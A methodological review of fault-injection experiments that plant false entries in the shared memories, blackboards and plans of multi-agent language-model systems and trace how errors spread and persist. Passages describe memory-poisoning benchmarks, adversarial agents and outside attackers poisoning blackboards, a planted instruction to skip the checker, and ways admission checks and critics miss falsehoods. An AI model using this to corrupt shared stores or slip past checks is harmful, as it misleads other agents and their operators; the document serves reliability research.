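# Fault-injection experiments on shared state in multi-agent AI systems: measuring how far errors spread and how long they last

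## Shared state in multi-agent systems and what a fault-injection experiment does

A multi-agent AI system is a group of agents that split a task between them. Each agent is a language model plus the ordinary software that assembles the model's input, runs the tools it calls and saves its output. One agent may look up facts while another does calculations and a third writes the report. The model retains nothing between calls, so whatever one agent learns from another has to be included in its input. That information often comes from *shared state*, which is any information that several agents read and write, such as a memory, a blackboard, a plan or a set of files.

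A common store also lets one agent's mistake reach many others. If one agent records a wrong sales figure, every agent that reads it later may build on it and spread the mistake through its own records. Researchers study this by deliberately putting a false record, called the *planted entry*, into a system and tracking which agents, steps, records and outputs it changes, and how long the errors last before someone corrects them.

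### Memories, blackboards, plans and files

Most language-model agents reset after each task, so an error ends with the task. If an agent keeps a store, errors can carry over into later tasks. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents whose behaviour depends on earlier sessions. Its definition of state includes memories, lists of open commitments, permissions, shared workspaces and records of past actions. Filtering the current prompt does not help once wrong information is in the store. The survey also found that research concentrates more on how agents accumulate and retrieve state than on how to repair it.

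Long-term memory works in a cycle. In each session of *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for poisoned memories, the agent receives retrieved memories followed by the task request. After the agent does the task, the benchmark passes a record of the session to the memory software, which may extract facts from it, rewrite them, merge them or link them to others. A false entry can therefore reappear later in different words.

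A *blackboard* is a shared workspace where agents post partial results for all to read, instead of messaging each other. *Terrarium* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to HEARSAY-II, a speech-understanding system from around 1980 in which independent modules combined their evidence through a central store. *Terrarium*'s own version, for language-model agents, is append-only, which means agents can read and add entries but not erase them.

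*Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (Han and Zhang, 2025) presents LbMAS, a system that depends completely on the blackboard. For each question, it creates experts suited to the topic, who work alongside a fixed planner, decider, critic, conflict-resolver and cleaner. Another model, the control unit, reads the question and the current blackboard and picks the agents for the next round. Each chosen agent in turn receives the whole blackboard as its prompt and posts its output back, so a false message can reach another agent within the same round. The loop stops when the decider gives a solution. If it has not given one after four rounds, all the agents answer from the blackboard, and the system keeps the answer most similar to the rest.

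Han and Zhang removed the separate memories agents usually have. All agents work from the same text on a blackboard, except in private areas where they can debate. This saves tokens, the word fragments by which providers bill. It also means that no agent has its own copy of the facts to check against the shared one, so a vote offers little protection when all the agents have read the same false entry.

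LbMAS does have three agents whose jobs bear on bad entries:

- The critic points out errors in messages and makes the agents responsible rethink them.
- The conflict-resolver looks for messages that contradict each other and sends their authors into a private discussion, after which each posts a new message.
- The cleaner deletes useless or redundant messages.

The conflict-resolver, cleaner and critic offer limited protection against errors. The conflict-resolver needs two messages that disagree, so it can't catch a single false figure that every agent copies. The cleaner looks for redundancy, and a false figure need not be redundant. The critic in this version has no tools and can only compare a claim with the rest of the blackboard and with what its model learned in training, so it might well notice a faulty step in a proof but has little chance of catching a false sales figure for a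 company.

The published results do not settle the matter, because Han and Zhang planted no faults. In their closest test, the cleaner marked redundant messages instead of deleting them. Accuracy fell from 85.17% to 84.38% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 72.6% to 71.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems. These drops equal nine questions out of 1,140 and eight out of 500, small enough to be chance in a system that samples its answers with some randomness. The agents ran on Llama-3.1-70b-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-72b-Instruct.

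In *PatchBoard*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted faults in three blackboard designs, 200 of each type per design, using the model Qwen-plus. One design was a plain blackboard and another imposed a structured format. In the third, their own, a fixed program checks every proposed change for format, permissions and task rules before it enters the store. Malformed entries got into the plain blackboard 81% of the time, into the structured one 23% of the time, and never into the third. False claims in the correct format got in 70%, 66% and 43% of the time, respectively. A format check cannot distinguish 10,500 from 105,000, because both are valid numbers. These rates measure only acceptance into the store, not what later agents did with the accepted claims.

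Plans and files can serve as a blackboard even when nobody intends them to. *An Accidental Blackboard* (Edwards-Alexander, 2026) describes ten engineers at the consultancy Thoughtworks who spent four days building an airline disruption system with coding agents, all in one code repository. The engineers had told the agents to keep their plans in the repository and commit changes continually, and the agents began to coordinate through the plans. When an agent marked a line as in progress, the others left it alone. When it marked the line complete, an agent waiting for that part went ahead, using the first agent's notes. Nobody planted an error, but a line wrongly marked complete would have led the waiting agent to build on something that did not exist. When the team pushed changes less often because the build system could not keep up, the agents stopped getting steady updates, and any correction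 would have been delayed too.

### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three terms for this kind of problem that people mix up in ordinary speech. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the cause of an error, or what investigators judge to be the cause.

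Many errors never lead to a failure. The system may not need the wrong part of its state, or something may overwrite it in time. An error spreads when one component's wrong output becomes a fault for the next component and produces an error there. Language-model agents spread errors by reusing text. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models how a single false statement can grow into a false consensus as agents keep reusing each other's context.

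Language models add a difficulty that Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. An ordinary integrity check confirms that a stored item is undamaged, but an undamaged item in an agent's store can still be wrong. They applied the three terms to 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, whose errors had all arisen naturally, and used Claude to annotate each record. In the 88 runs from Who&When, a public collection of such failures, the fault typically entered 18% of the way through, and the visible symptom came much later. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but agents acted on that evidence in only 7. No response fully removed the wrong state, and usually the agents changed their next action but kept the belief behind it.

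That last result calls for caution because the sample contained only failures, so it excluded any run in which the agents repaired everything and answered correctly. Identifying where a natural error began also takes judgement. In 37 of the 88 runs, Wang and colleagues put the origin earlier than the step that human labellers had marked as decisive.

*Fault injection* avoids both problems. The experimenter introduces a chosen fault at a known place and time and observes its effects, whether or not the run fails. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, trace the method from simulated hardware faults in processors and memory to "chaos engineering", in which companies disturb their own live services to see whether they keep working. The faults being studied are often too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI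 Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends injecting them where one agent delegates to another, arguing that an error gains authority each time an agent relays it.

An experiment usually compares *paired runs* of the same task under the same settings, one clean and one with the planted entry. Zhou and colleagues sent even their clean runs through the injection software, set to change nothing, so that the software could not explain a difference. They also checked that each fault had been injected, because some runs ended before the fault was due. Counting those as runs that withstood the fault would overstate the system's robustness.

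### An invented example

Suppose six agents (a planner, a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a checker and a publisher) share a store for 20 steps while they prepare a sales report. The store holds the entry "10,500 units sold", and the experimenter adds a zero. The log below omits steps unrelated to the false figure. D1 and D2 are *derived records*, which are stored items that an agent based on the planted entry, directly or through another record.

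| Step | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Experimenter | Changes "10,500 units sold" to "105,000 units sold" |
| 6 | Analyst | Reads the entry and writes revenue record D1 from it |
| 9 | Planner | Uses D1 to write plan item D2 |
| 11 | Writer | Uses D1 in a draft |
| 13 | Checker | Reads the original figure and flags the entry |
| 14 | – | The entry goes back to 10,500 |
| 16 | Publisher | Uses D2 in the final report |
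| 18 | – | D1 gets a new, correct value from a recomputation |
| 20 | – | The run ends with D2 still wrong |

The change at step 4 is the fault. The false entry, D1 and D2 are errors. The failure comes at step 16, when the publisher puts D2 into the report. The report is wrong even though the checker worked as intended and the sales entry has been correct for two steps by then.

### Why the final answer is not enough

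The usual way to test a multi-agent system is to mark its final answer right or wrong. In the example, a marker would record one wrong report, just as it would if the store had been clean throughout and the publisher had mistyped a number. If the publisher had happened to leave D2 out, the marker would record a success, even though D2 would still be in the store for the next task to use. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *From Local Errors to System Failures* that different patterns of adopting and correcting an error can end in the same mark.

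Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026), in *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, corrupted tables and text extracted from source documents and compared 614 paired runs on 32 tasks, using GPT-5-mini, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-235B. In 40.3% of the runs, the agents took a substantially different course from the clean run and still answered correctly. In another 15.3%, they took much the same course but answered incorrectly. The first group typically used about one and a half times as many tokens as a clean run, while the second used about the same number, so an operator monitoring token use would have tended to flag the correct runs and miss the incorrect ones.

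Zhou and colleagues disturbed the messages between agents and found the same gap at a larger scale. Of 15,882 faults that reached their target, 89.4% had a recorded downstream effect and 80.2% ended in a failed task. In 1,457 runs, the fault had an effect but the task still succeeded.

A weak effect on the outcome is also hard to interpret. Nakamura and colleagues poisoned the communication of ten GPT-4.1-mini agents who were scheduling meetings through blackboards. After three rounds of poisoning, schedule quality fell from 81.8 to 79.1 on a 100-point scale, well within the ordinary variation between runs. One cannot tell from the score whether few agents believed the false messages, or most did and the schedule happened to survive.

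The mark also doesn't measure duration, because it describes a single moment. The report can be the same whether someone corrected a false entry within one step or the entry misled agents for fifteen. To find out how far a false entry spread and how long it lasted, the experimenter needs a log of who read what, who wrote what, and when.

### Where studies plant the fault

Many experiments that bear on shared state inject faults somewhere other than the store. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026), for example, presents a tool that can inject faults at model calls, at tool calls, and where agents send or receive messages. A false statement injected this way becomes shared state only if an agent accepts it and writes it to the store. If that never happens, the experiment has measured the caution of the first agent to see the statement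 and provides little evidence of how the others would have treated a stored falsehood. Of the five places in the table, only the store allows a direct test of shared state. The rates from all these studies were measured on the models listed, several of which are small or already old, and may not hold for stronger ones.

| Where the fault enters | Example | Models | Direct test of shared state? |
|---|---|---|---|
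| Store | Zhang and colleagues: false claims written to three kinds of blackboard | Qwen-plus | Yes |
| Message | Zhou and colleagues: lost or altered messages between agents | Three model configurations | No: the receiver must first pass it on to the store |
| Prompt | Yu and colleagues: errors in the input of one agent or of all | Three Qwen models | No: an agent must first adopt it and record it |
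| Tool result | *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*: faults at tool calls | Depends on the system under test | No: an agent must first record the result |
| Source document | Mazhar and colleagues: corrupted tables and text from attached files | GPT-5-mini, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-235B | No: an agent must first post what it extracted |

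## Choosing the false entry and planting it

An experimenter must choose the kind of error, where and when to plant it, how many false entries to plant, and which agents can read them. These choices can determine the result. In one of the workflows that Zhou and colleagues tested, altering the meaning of a message made 3.1% of software-repair runs fail, while delivering an incomplete message made all of them fail.

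### The kind of error

A wrong value, such as a false number, name or date in an otherwise true record, is the easiest error to score. Yu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 separately grade 200 pairs of clean and altered outputs. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.93 on the increase in factual error but only 0.75 on hallucination. The false value needs the right format because a store may check for it. The strictest blackboard that Zhang and colleagues tested did so.

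The origin of a wrong value may affect how long it stays hidden. In the natural failures from Who&When, Wang and colleagues found that a fabricated fact typically led to a visible symptom after 5 steps, and a misread observation after 8.5. Only ten of those failures began with a misread observation, so the evidence is weak. Still, it gives experimenters some reason to alter something an agent has looked up if they want to measure how long errors last.

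Missing content is harder to notice than altered content. Zhou and colleagues, whose results date from October 2026, put faults into messages between agents running on DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B or Qwen3.5-9B. They called a failure silent if the agents carried on with no immediate sign of trouble and the task then failed. Of the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 20.7% were silent. The share was 76.2% when part of a message's content was missing and 26.3% when its meaning was altered. It was zero when the message at the final handoff never arrived. A workflow stalls if a message it is waiting for doesn't arrive, but it can mistake an incomplete message for a complete one and continue.

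The 76.2% may partly reflect a strict definition of success. In one run on a Reddit task, a message lost three required pieces of evidence, the verifying agent accepted it anyway, and the final answer was still right. Zhou and colleagues counted the run as a failure because the answer no longer had the required support. The more harmful kind of fault also varied with the task. On online-shopping tasks, altered meaning made 99.6% of runs fail, while missing content made 53.0% fail. In software repair, missing content did more harm. It's worth trying both kinds on the actual task before choosing one.

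An experimenter might instead choose a false preference because few agents can contradict it. In the scheduling task that Nakamura and colleagues used, each agent has private information about which meeting slots suit it. If a planted post misstates one agent's preferred slot, only that agent knows it is wrong. The preference has to be specific enough to score. For *ConsistencyGate*, a July study of false facts in a single agent's memory, Zhang and Li (2026) built some of their test facts from people's descriptions of themselves. They kept statements with a checkable detail, such as ten years of work as a nurse, and dropped vague ones, such as a liking for the outdoors.

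A false instruction, such as "publish without waiting for the checker", tests agents' obedience more than their beliefs. It suits an experiment about attackers but is less useful for studying how a mistake spreads, because the result depends heavily on how the agents are prompted to handle instructions found in data. Yu and colleagues, for example, prompt their agents to treat documents and messages as evidence, not as instructions. In a system with that rule, a planted instruction would mainly show whether the agents follow the rule.

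A bad plan can misdirect agents even when every fact in the store is right. It might mark an unfinished step as complete or put two steps in the wrong order. A planning error is the natural fault to plant in teams that coordinate through a plan, as the Thoughtworks coding agents did. Such an error is hard to detect early in a run, when the agents have little to compare the plan with.

### The place

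Terrarium, the testbed that Nakamura and colleagues built, lets an experimenter closely control which agents see a false entry. It can run several blackboards at once, and a graph sets which agents belong to each board. An experimenter can therefore plant the same sentence on a board that two agents share or on one that all ten share, and change nothing else. The sender of a message can also choose its recipients.

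Because the boards are append-only, the planted entry's wording and position stay fixed for the whole run, and any correction has to be a new post with its own place in the log. Agents read and post through tool calls, so a transcript that includes those calls shows when each agent fetched the board. Seeded set-ups let another team recreate the same agents, preferences and constraints. The log can't show whether an agent believed what it fetched. An append-only board is also a poor model of a store in which agents edit each other's records.

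Nakamura and colleagues also varied who planted the false entries. An adversarial agent inside the team could only tamper with its own blackboard and misstate its own preferences, while an outside attacker could target any agent or board. One adversarial agent lowered the average schedule score by only 0.1 points, while scores varied by about nine points between runs, so the results do not support their claim that a single adversarial agent is enough to misalign the whole system.

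An entry can also be in the store without reaching any agent. In Zhang and colleagues' own blackboard design, each agent receives only a limited view of the store. If the records an agent is allowed to read exceed its budget, the software compresses older and less important ones into summaries. A false entry among the summarized records might reach the agent reworded, or not at all. The software logs a fingerprint of every view, so an experimenter who saves the views can check which text each agent received.

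In any system, the experimenter needs to specify exactly where the fault goes. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* lets an experimenter select a fault's target by event type, work phase, acting agent, sender, receiver and channel. For a store, the equivalent is specifying the record and field to change.

### The moment

A false entry is easier to catch while the evidence against it is still at hand. Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Lose the Thread*, an October study, built a single agent with a small memory that holds a plan and a list of confirmed facts. When its conversation history becomes cluttered, the agent can clear the history and continue with only the task and this memory. In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues describe how they altered memory entries by hand in runs that had otherwise succeeded. The tasks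 came from GAIA, a set of questions that call for web research. The outcome depended on when they made the change:

- Right after the agent wrote its plan, it followed the altered plan to the end without objection. It had not yet gathered any evidence that could make the plan look wrong.
- Several steps after the agent had confirmed a fact, it often noticed that the stored version was now different, because the search results behind the fact were still in its history.
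- If the agent had stored the fact before clearing its history, it never recovered from the change.

Zhu and colleagues don't name the model or give counts for any of these cases, so "often" and "never" could describe five runs or fifty. They also overstate their case when they call the last kind of corruption undetectable in principle. The agent had no reason to look the fact up again, but it could have done so with its web search tool. In a team, another agent might also still have the original evidence in its own history. The pattern is plausible and worth testing in an experiment that reports counts.

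Zhou and colleagues counted outcomes for a related case in teams, although they removed messages instead of falsifying them. They compared 110 runs on website-administration tasks with DeepSeek V4 Flash, in two workflows where the evidence had only one route. When they removed a tool result while the agents were still browsing, a later result arrived in 82 runs, and 74 of those succeeded. The 28 runs without a later result all failed. When they removed the message at the final handoff, after browsing had ended, none of the 110 runs succeeded.

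The step at which a fault is planted does not by itself determine what an experiment tests, because agents choose what to look at next. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gave single agents false tool results in retail and airline tasks. In one type of fault, the tool reported that it had changed a booking when it hadn't, and the agent could discover this by reading the reservation again. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged reservation before it first used the false report in all 29 runs, while DeepSeek V4 Pro never saw it in 30 runs. The same fault therefore tested whether GPT-5.6 Luna would accept evidence it had already seen over the false report, and whether DeepSeek V4 Pro would look for evidence at all.

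The remedy is to describe the moment of injection by events as well as by step: after the record enters the store, before any agent reads it, and while the true figure is still available in a named place. As a further check, He and colleagues accepted a test case only after finding at least one legitimate course of action in which the agent would see the contrary evidence before using the false claim. Without that check, an experimenter may blame agents for missing something they had no way to find.

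### How many entries, and who sees them

Planting one false entry per run is the best default for measuring spread, because every effect then has a single origin. A second, independent fault contributed to 26 of the 95 natural failures that Wang and colleagues studied, but if an experimenter plants two false figures and a report comes out wrong, separating their effects takes further runs. Repeating a single planting many times gives better estimates of rates than planting many entries at once.

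Planting more entries makes sense when testing how much falsehood a system can take. Besides the three rounds of poisoning already described, Nakamura and colleagues tried one round and two rounds, which lowered the average schedule score by 1.0 and 1.2 points, respectively. Three rounds lowered it further, but all these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

*ConsistencyGate* reports a figure that could easily be mistaken for a result, although it reflects how many errors were planted. Zhang and Li measure a contamination rate, the share of facts admitted to memory that are false. They made half of the candidate facts false on purpose, so a memory that accepts everything has a rate of 50%. The rate stays at 50% throughout a run of 100 turns because true and false facts keep arriving in equal numbers. Since the experiment's design sets this rate, it doesn't measure how often agents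 write false memories in ordinary use.

Zhang and Li measured how much a filter lowers the share of false facts among those admitted. The filter prompts a language model five times to score how well the source supports a fact, on a scale from 0 to 1, and admits the fact if the average is at least 0.7. They tested it with Qwen2.5-32B on 50 true and 50 false facts planted in real long conversations. The false share fell from 50% to 34.1%, which corresponds to the filter admitting 29 of the true facts and 15 of the false ones.

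Even the 34.1% depends on the planted share. Let *p* be the share of candidate facts that are false. The filter admits 30% of false facts and 58% of true ones, so the contamination rate after filtering is

0.30*p* / (0.30*p* + 0.58(1 − *p*)).

At *p* = 0.5 this gives 34%. If only one candidate in ten were false, the same filter would give about 5%. A study should therefore report how many false entries it planted, their share of the store, and separate acceptance rates for true and false entries.

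The experimenter also has to choose whether to plant each entry once or keep putting it back. In a small test of repairs, Zhou and colleagues corrupted the evidence in a workflow with a single route. Their protection, which fetched fresh evidence, rescued all 18 runs when they corrupted only the first delivery, but none when they corrupted the replacement deliveries too. Repeated planting simulates a different fault from a single bad write, in which a store keeps restoring a false value, perhaps because it copies from a faulty source.

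Finally, the experimenter chooses which agents can read the entry. If all agents read it directly, they may all adopt it without any agent passing it on, and accuracy may fall much further than when only one agent gets the error, as Yu and colleagues found. This is a fair test of a shared store, where every agent can read a bad record. To test whether agents pass errors to each other, the experimenter should let only one agent read the entry and track what reaches the others.

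Whether the system keeps a clean copy matters just as much. One of Zhou and colleagues' workflows sent the original evidence to the deciding agent both directly and through the verifier. Under the faults they injected, it completed 53.0% of its tasks, compared with 3.3% and 3.2% for the two workflows without the direct route. The advantage nearly vanished when the fault occurred before the routes split, because both routes then carried the same error.

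### Making the edit

The planted entry should differ from the true one in a single detail and read just as naturally. Yu and colleagues prompted a language model to make a minimal, fluent edit that left unrelated content alone and, for factual errors, changed a concrete name, relation, date or quantity. The model also had to describe what it changed, so that the experimenter could check the edit. Zhang and Li made the same kind of edit, changing "Caroline moved from Sweden 4 years ago" into a sentence about Germany.

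They then had both versions rewritten as natural conversation. This makes the false sentence fit its surroundings, but the two versions may differ in more than the country. A stricter method is to rewrite the true sentence first and then change only that one detail.

Clumsy edits make a system look better than it is. In Zhang and Li's synthetic test set, one of the four types of false fact ends with a clause that contradicts it, which makes the entry easy to recognize as false. The filter reduced contamination to 1.2% on that set. The source texts were also short and unambiguous, so clumsy edits can't explain the whole gap between 34.1% and 1.2%. Zhang and Li treat the 1.2% result as an upper bound on how well the filter works.

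The experimenter should also read the records around the entry. If the store lists monthly sales that add up to 10,500, a changed total contradicts them, and any agent that adds them up will notice. The experiment may still be a good one, but its description should mention the monthly figures.

A third version of the run, with a harmless rewording in place of the false detail, can show whether editing itself has an effect. Yu and colleagues included a version that changed only style when they tested the effect of disabling an agent's prompt. The same idea works for a stored record, where "10,500 units sold" could become "sales of 10,500 units".

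### Confirming the edit and concealing it

An attempt to plant an entry can fail because the run ends too early or the store rejects the change. In the main experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 318 of 16,200 scheduled faults never reached their target. Of 1,191 faults, He and colleagues lost only 2, and they counted a fault as triggered only if the agent had received the false content. Confirming this for a store requires reading the entry back right after the write and searching the agents' saved inputs for it.

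A run should be excluded if the false entry never got into the store, because there was no fault. If the entry was stored but no agent read it, the run should stay in the results with an exposure of zero, because dropping such runs would overstate how readily stored errors spread.

If the store has an admission check, the experimenter must also decide whether to send the false entry through it, to measure how well the check works, or write the entry directly into the store, to measure what happens once a falsehood is inside. Mixing the two methods obscures both effects, because a low adoption rate could mean either that the check works well or that the agents are sceptical.

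Yu and colleagues told their graders not to assume that the edit had worked, and had them score the clean and altered outputs separately. In an older procedure, the graders also received details of the injected fault and were told to ignore them. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure was not fully blind.

Agents may discover that the entry is false, since that is part of what the experiment measures, but they should not learn that someone planted it. If they did, they might distrust the whole store or treat the task as a test. The record of the injection should therefore be kept where the agents can't read it. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes an injector that writes each fault to a separate file and never to the trace that the fault detector reads. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* instead marks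 the affected step as faulted in the main trace, which is convenient for debugging but would reveal the fault to any agent or grader with access to that trace.

An attentive agent can also detect the edit from a new time stamp, an unfamiliar author or an extra version in the file's history. The experimenter should keep the original author and time stamp and hide the version that holds the true value, unless agents are supposed to be able to use version history to catch errors.

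### The planted entry as a protocol line

For each test case, He and colleagues fix the target, the point of injection, what the agent has seen by then, the false content, how long the fault persists, and the agent's tools and permissions. The six-agent sales example needs the same details. Its added zero is a wrong value that leaves a recognisable trace, because any revenue figure that an agent calculates from it comes out ten times too high. A smaller change, say to 10,900, would be harder for the checker to notice but also harder for the experimenter to follow. With these choices made, the line could read:

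> Six agents work on a sales report for 20 steps. The clean run and the faulted run start from the same saved state at the end of step 3. At step 4 of the faulted run, before any agent has read the sales entry, the experimenters bypass any admission check and change "10,500 units sold" to "105,000 units sold" in the store. They keep the entry's author, time stamp and other wording. They make the change only once, even if an agent later corrects it, and log it outside the store. All six agents can read the entry. In the faulted run, the figure 10,500 remains only in the source document, which the checker can open. The experimenters exclude the pair of runs if the faulted run's store does not hold 105,000 at the end of step 4, but keep it if no agent reads the entry. They publish the number of pairs and the prompts, model versions and sampling settings of all six agents.

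## Finding out which later steps the entry changed

The sales protocol produces two logs, one from the clean run and one from the run with the added zero. The false figure caused some of the differences between them, but others would have appeared anyway because the same agents rarely do a task the same way twice. To tell these apart, the experimenter must know how much clean runs differ from one another and have a rule for deciding when an agent has accepted the false content.

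### What to hold fixed

In their paired runs, Mazhar and colleagues kept the same agent roles and prompts, tool software, shared workspace layout, stopping and retry rules, and random seeds. They also set the temperature to 0. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is, and at 0 the model should always pick the most likely word.

None of this keeps tool responses the same between runs. A web search, for example, may return a different answer an hour later. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026), a test bench for single agents, solves this by saving every tool response during the clean run, together with the tool's name, its arguments and the number of the call. During the faulted run, a matching call gets the saved response, except at one chosen call, where the software alters it. Any call that did not occur in the clean run goes to the real tool, so tool responses are strictly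 controlled only until the agent makes such a call.

Mazumder and Lia reran 36 of their 120 test scenarios with the same saved tool responses and got the same pass or fail verdicts. They conclude that any difference between two runs must come from the fault, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. Two runs can reach the same verdict by different steps, and saved tool responses don't hold the model's own choices constant.

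In a team with a shared store, the experimenter can replay tool responses in the same way, but not reads from the store. The store's later contents depend on what the agents write, which is part of what the experiment measures.

### How much clean runs differ

Identical settings don't produce identical runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports the results of running several coding agents ten times each on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of real software problems. The share of problems solved varied between repetitions, even at temperature 0. For one agent, built on Qwen3-32B, the share varied more at temperature 0 (1.2%) than at 0.6 (0.7%).

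A small early difference can decide a whole run if agents keep reading what they wrote before. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) describes two runs of gemma-3-27b-it with the same settings and starting store but different random seeds. At the first step, both runs retrieved eight records, seven of which asserted the same false value. In one run the model then wrote the truth, and it went on to do so in 148 of 150 writes. In the other it wrote the falsehood, and did so 146 times. These were the two most extreme of 44 runs, so most pairs would look more alike. But if an experimenter had also changed an entry in one of these two runs, they would have been tempted to attribute the difference to that change.

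Repeating the clean run several times and comparing the clean runs with each other, using the same measure as for the faulted run, shows how much runs differ without a fault. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) tested agents that place medical orders, running each task five times with identical inputs and no planted fault, and recorded the turn at which the runs first disagreed. If clean runs already diverge at turn 4, a faulted run that diverges from a clean one at turn 4 is weak evidence that the fault caused the difference.

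The type of difference between runs can also be informative. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) sorts the first difference between two runs of a company's document-search system into four types: the runs choose different tools or document collections, search differently, reason differently, or make a different number of searches. An experimenter could sort the differences between pairs of clean runs this way, then those between clean and faulted runs, and look for types that are more common in the second set. Both comparisons need to use the same cut-offs, since these affect the sorting. For example, the paper counts two search queries as different if their similarity is below 0.40.

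### What to log

Mazhar and colleagues logged which agent acted next, each tool call and whether it succeeded, each write to the shared workspace, each agent's output and the final answer. They also logged reads and, for every output, the earlier items it drew on. These links form a dependency graph, which an experimenter can use to list everything downstream of a corrupted item.

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* presents llmmas-otel, a tool that logs a run as nested events: the task, its phases, each agent's steps, and the messages, tool calls and model calls within them. For each message it stores the sender, the receiver, a short preview and a hash, which is a fingerprint that changes if any character of the text changes. Matching hashes show that an agent passed a text on word for word, but a paraphrase gets a new hash and looks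 like a new message. The tool has no event type for reading or writing a shared store, and users have to compare the paired runs themselves.

For shared state, the log should therefore include the step, the agent, the record, its version and the exact text that reached the model for each read. Each write needs the same details, plus a list of the records in the model's input at the time. Such a log can establish exposure, meaning that an agent received the planted entry or something derived from it, but not that the agent used it. If every agent gets the whole blackboard as its prompt, the dependency graph will link every output to every entry. The graph therefore sets an upper limit on what the entry changed, provided that no information travelled by a route outside the log.

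### Comparing the paths of two runs

An April 2026 study by Mazhar and colleagues shows how much one can learn by comparing what agents did, without judging what they wrote. Each agent specialised in tables, documents, images, audio, computation, fact-checking or writing the final answer. A coordinator, itself a language model, looked at the shared workspace and chose which agent acted next. The agents did not message each other; each read the entries relevant to its job and wrote its result back to the workspace.

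The tasks came from GAIA, and all had attached files. Mazhar and colleagues corrupted the content extracted from those files. For example, they swapped columns, changed a unit without changing its label, deleted a section, blurred an image or added noise to a recording.

To compare two runs, they reduced each event to a short signature. The signature for a tool call keeps the tool, the operation and whether it succeeded, and drops the text that came back. A run then becomes a sequence of signatures, *S* for the clean run and *S′* for the faulted one. The edit distance ED(*S*, *S′*) is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer sequence gives the normalized edit distance:

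*d* = ED(*S*, *S′*) / max(|*S*|, |*S′*|)

A value of 0 means that the two runs took the same path, and 1 means that their paths had nothing in common. The same alignment gives the first divergence point, the earliest position at which the signatures differ:

*t*\* = min { *t* : *S*ₜ ≠ *S′*ₜ }

Suppose the clean run goes from planner to analyst to writer to publisher, and the faulted run adds a checker between the analyst and the writer. The sequences differ by one insertion, and the longer one has five events, so *d* = 1/5 = 0.2. They first differ at the third event, so *t*\* = 3.

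Mazhar and colleagues repeated the clean run five times on 20 of the tasks. The distances between clean runs had a mean of 0.05, a median of 0 and an interquartile range of 0.117. Since the median was 0, the interquartile range must start at 0, so about a quarter of the clean pairs differed by 0.117 or more. A distance of 0.1 in a single faulted run is therefore no evidence that the fault had any effect.

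The 614 pairs of clean and faulted runs divide as follows:

| | Same outcome as the clean run | Different outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Same path** | 4.5% | 15.3% |
| **Changed path** | 40.3% | 39.9% |

A change of path is a poor sign that the outcome has changed. The outcome differed in 77% of the faulted runs that followed the same path as the clean run, and in half of those that took a different path. In one task with a watermarked image, both runs went from the planner to the image specialist to the final writer and made the same tool calls, but the faulted run left some fractions out of its answer. In a task with stray symbols in a spreadsheet's number cells, the faulted run took nine steps instead of three, as agents repeated calculations and checked facts, but it reached the same answer as the clean run.

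Mazhar and colleagues call the 40.3% "recovered", but they mean only that the outcome matched the clean run's, which may itself have been wrong. Their token-use figures suggest that it often was. The answer was wrong in 76.2% of runs that used less than 1.2 times the tokens of the clean run, and in 83.7% of those that used more than twice as many. With so many wrong answers, it is hard to see how nearly half of all runs could have matched a correct clean run. An experimenter should check both runs against the true answer and report separately the tasks that the clean run got right, because only those can show damage or recovery.

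Of the runs whose path changed, 80.6% used different agents or tools, or the same ones in a different order. 37.4% ran longer than the clean run and 25.3% stopped early, and a run could fall into more than one of these groups. The rates also depended on the model. GPT-5-mini left the clean run's path but still reached its outcome in 48.6% of its runs, compared with 38.3% for Qwen3-235B and 35.4% for Llama-3.1-70B. Mazhar and colleagues warn that a different coordinator or different checks would change all these numbers.

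The first divergence point shows when the agents' visible behaviour changed. Faults that garbled a file tended to show up in the first tenth of a run. A subtly wrong number could pass through extraction and show up only when an agent calculated with it. If the number never led any agent to act differently, there was no divergence point, even though the store had held different figures since the start of the run. Finding that kind of change requires looking at what the agents wrote.

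### Deciding whether an agent adopted the error

An agent *adopts* the false content if its output asserts or depends on it, but not if it repeats the content only to reject it. An analyst who writes "105,000 units sold" has adopted the false figure, and so has a planner who books a bigger warehouse because of it without mentioning it. A checker who writes that 105,000 must be a typing error has been exposed to the figure but has not adopted it.

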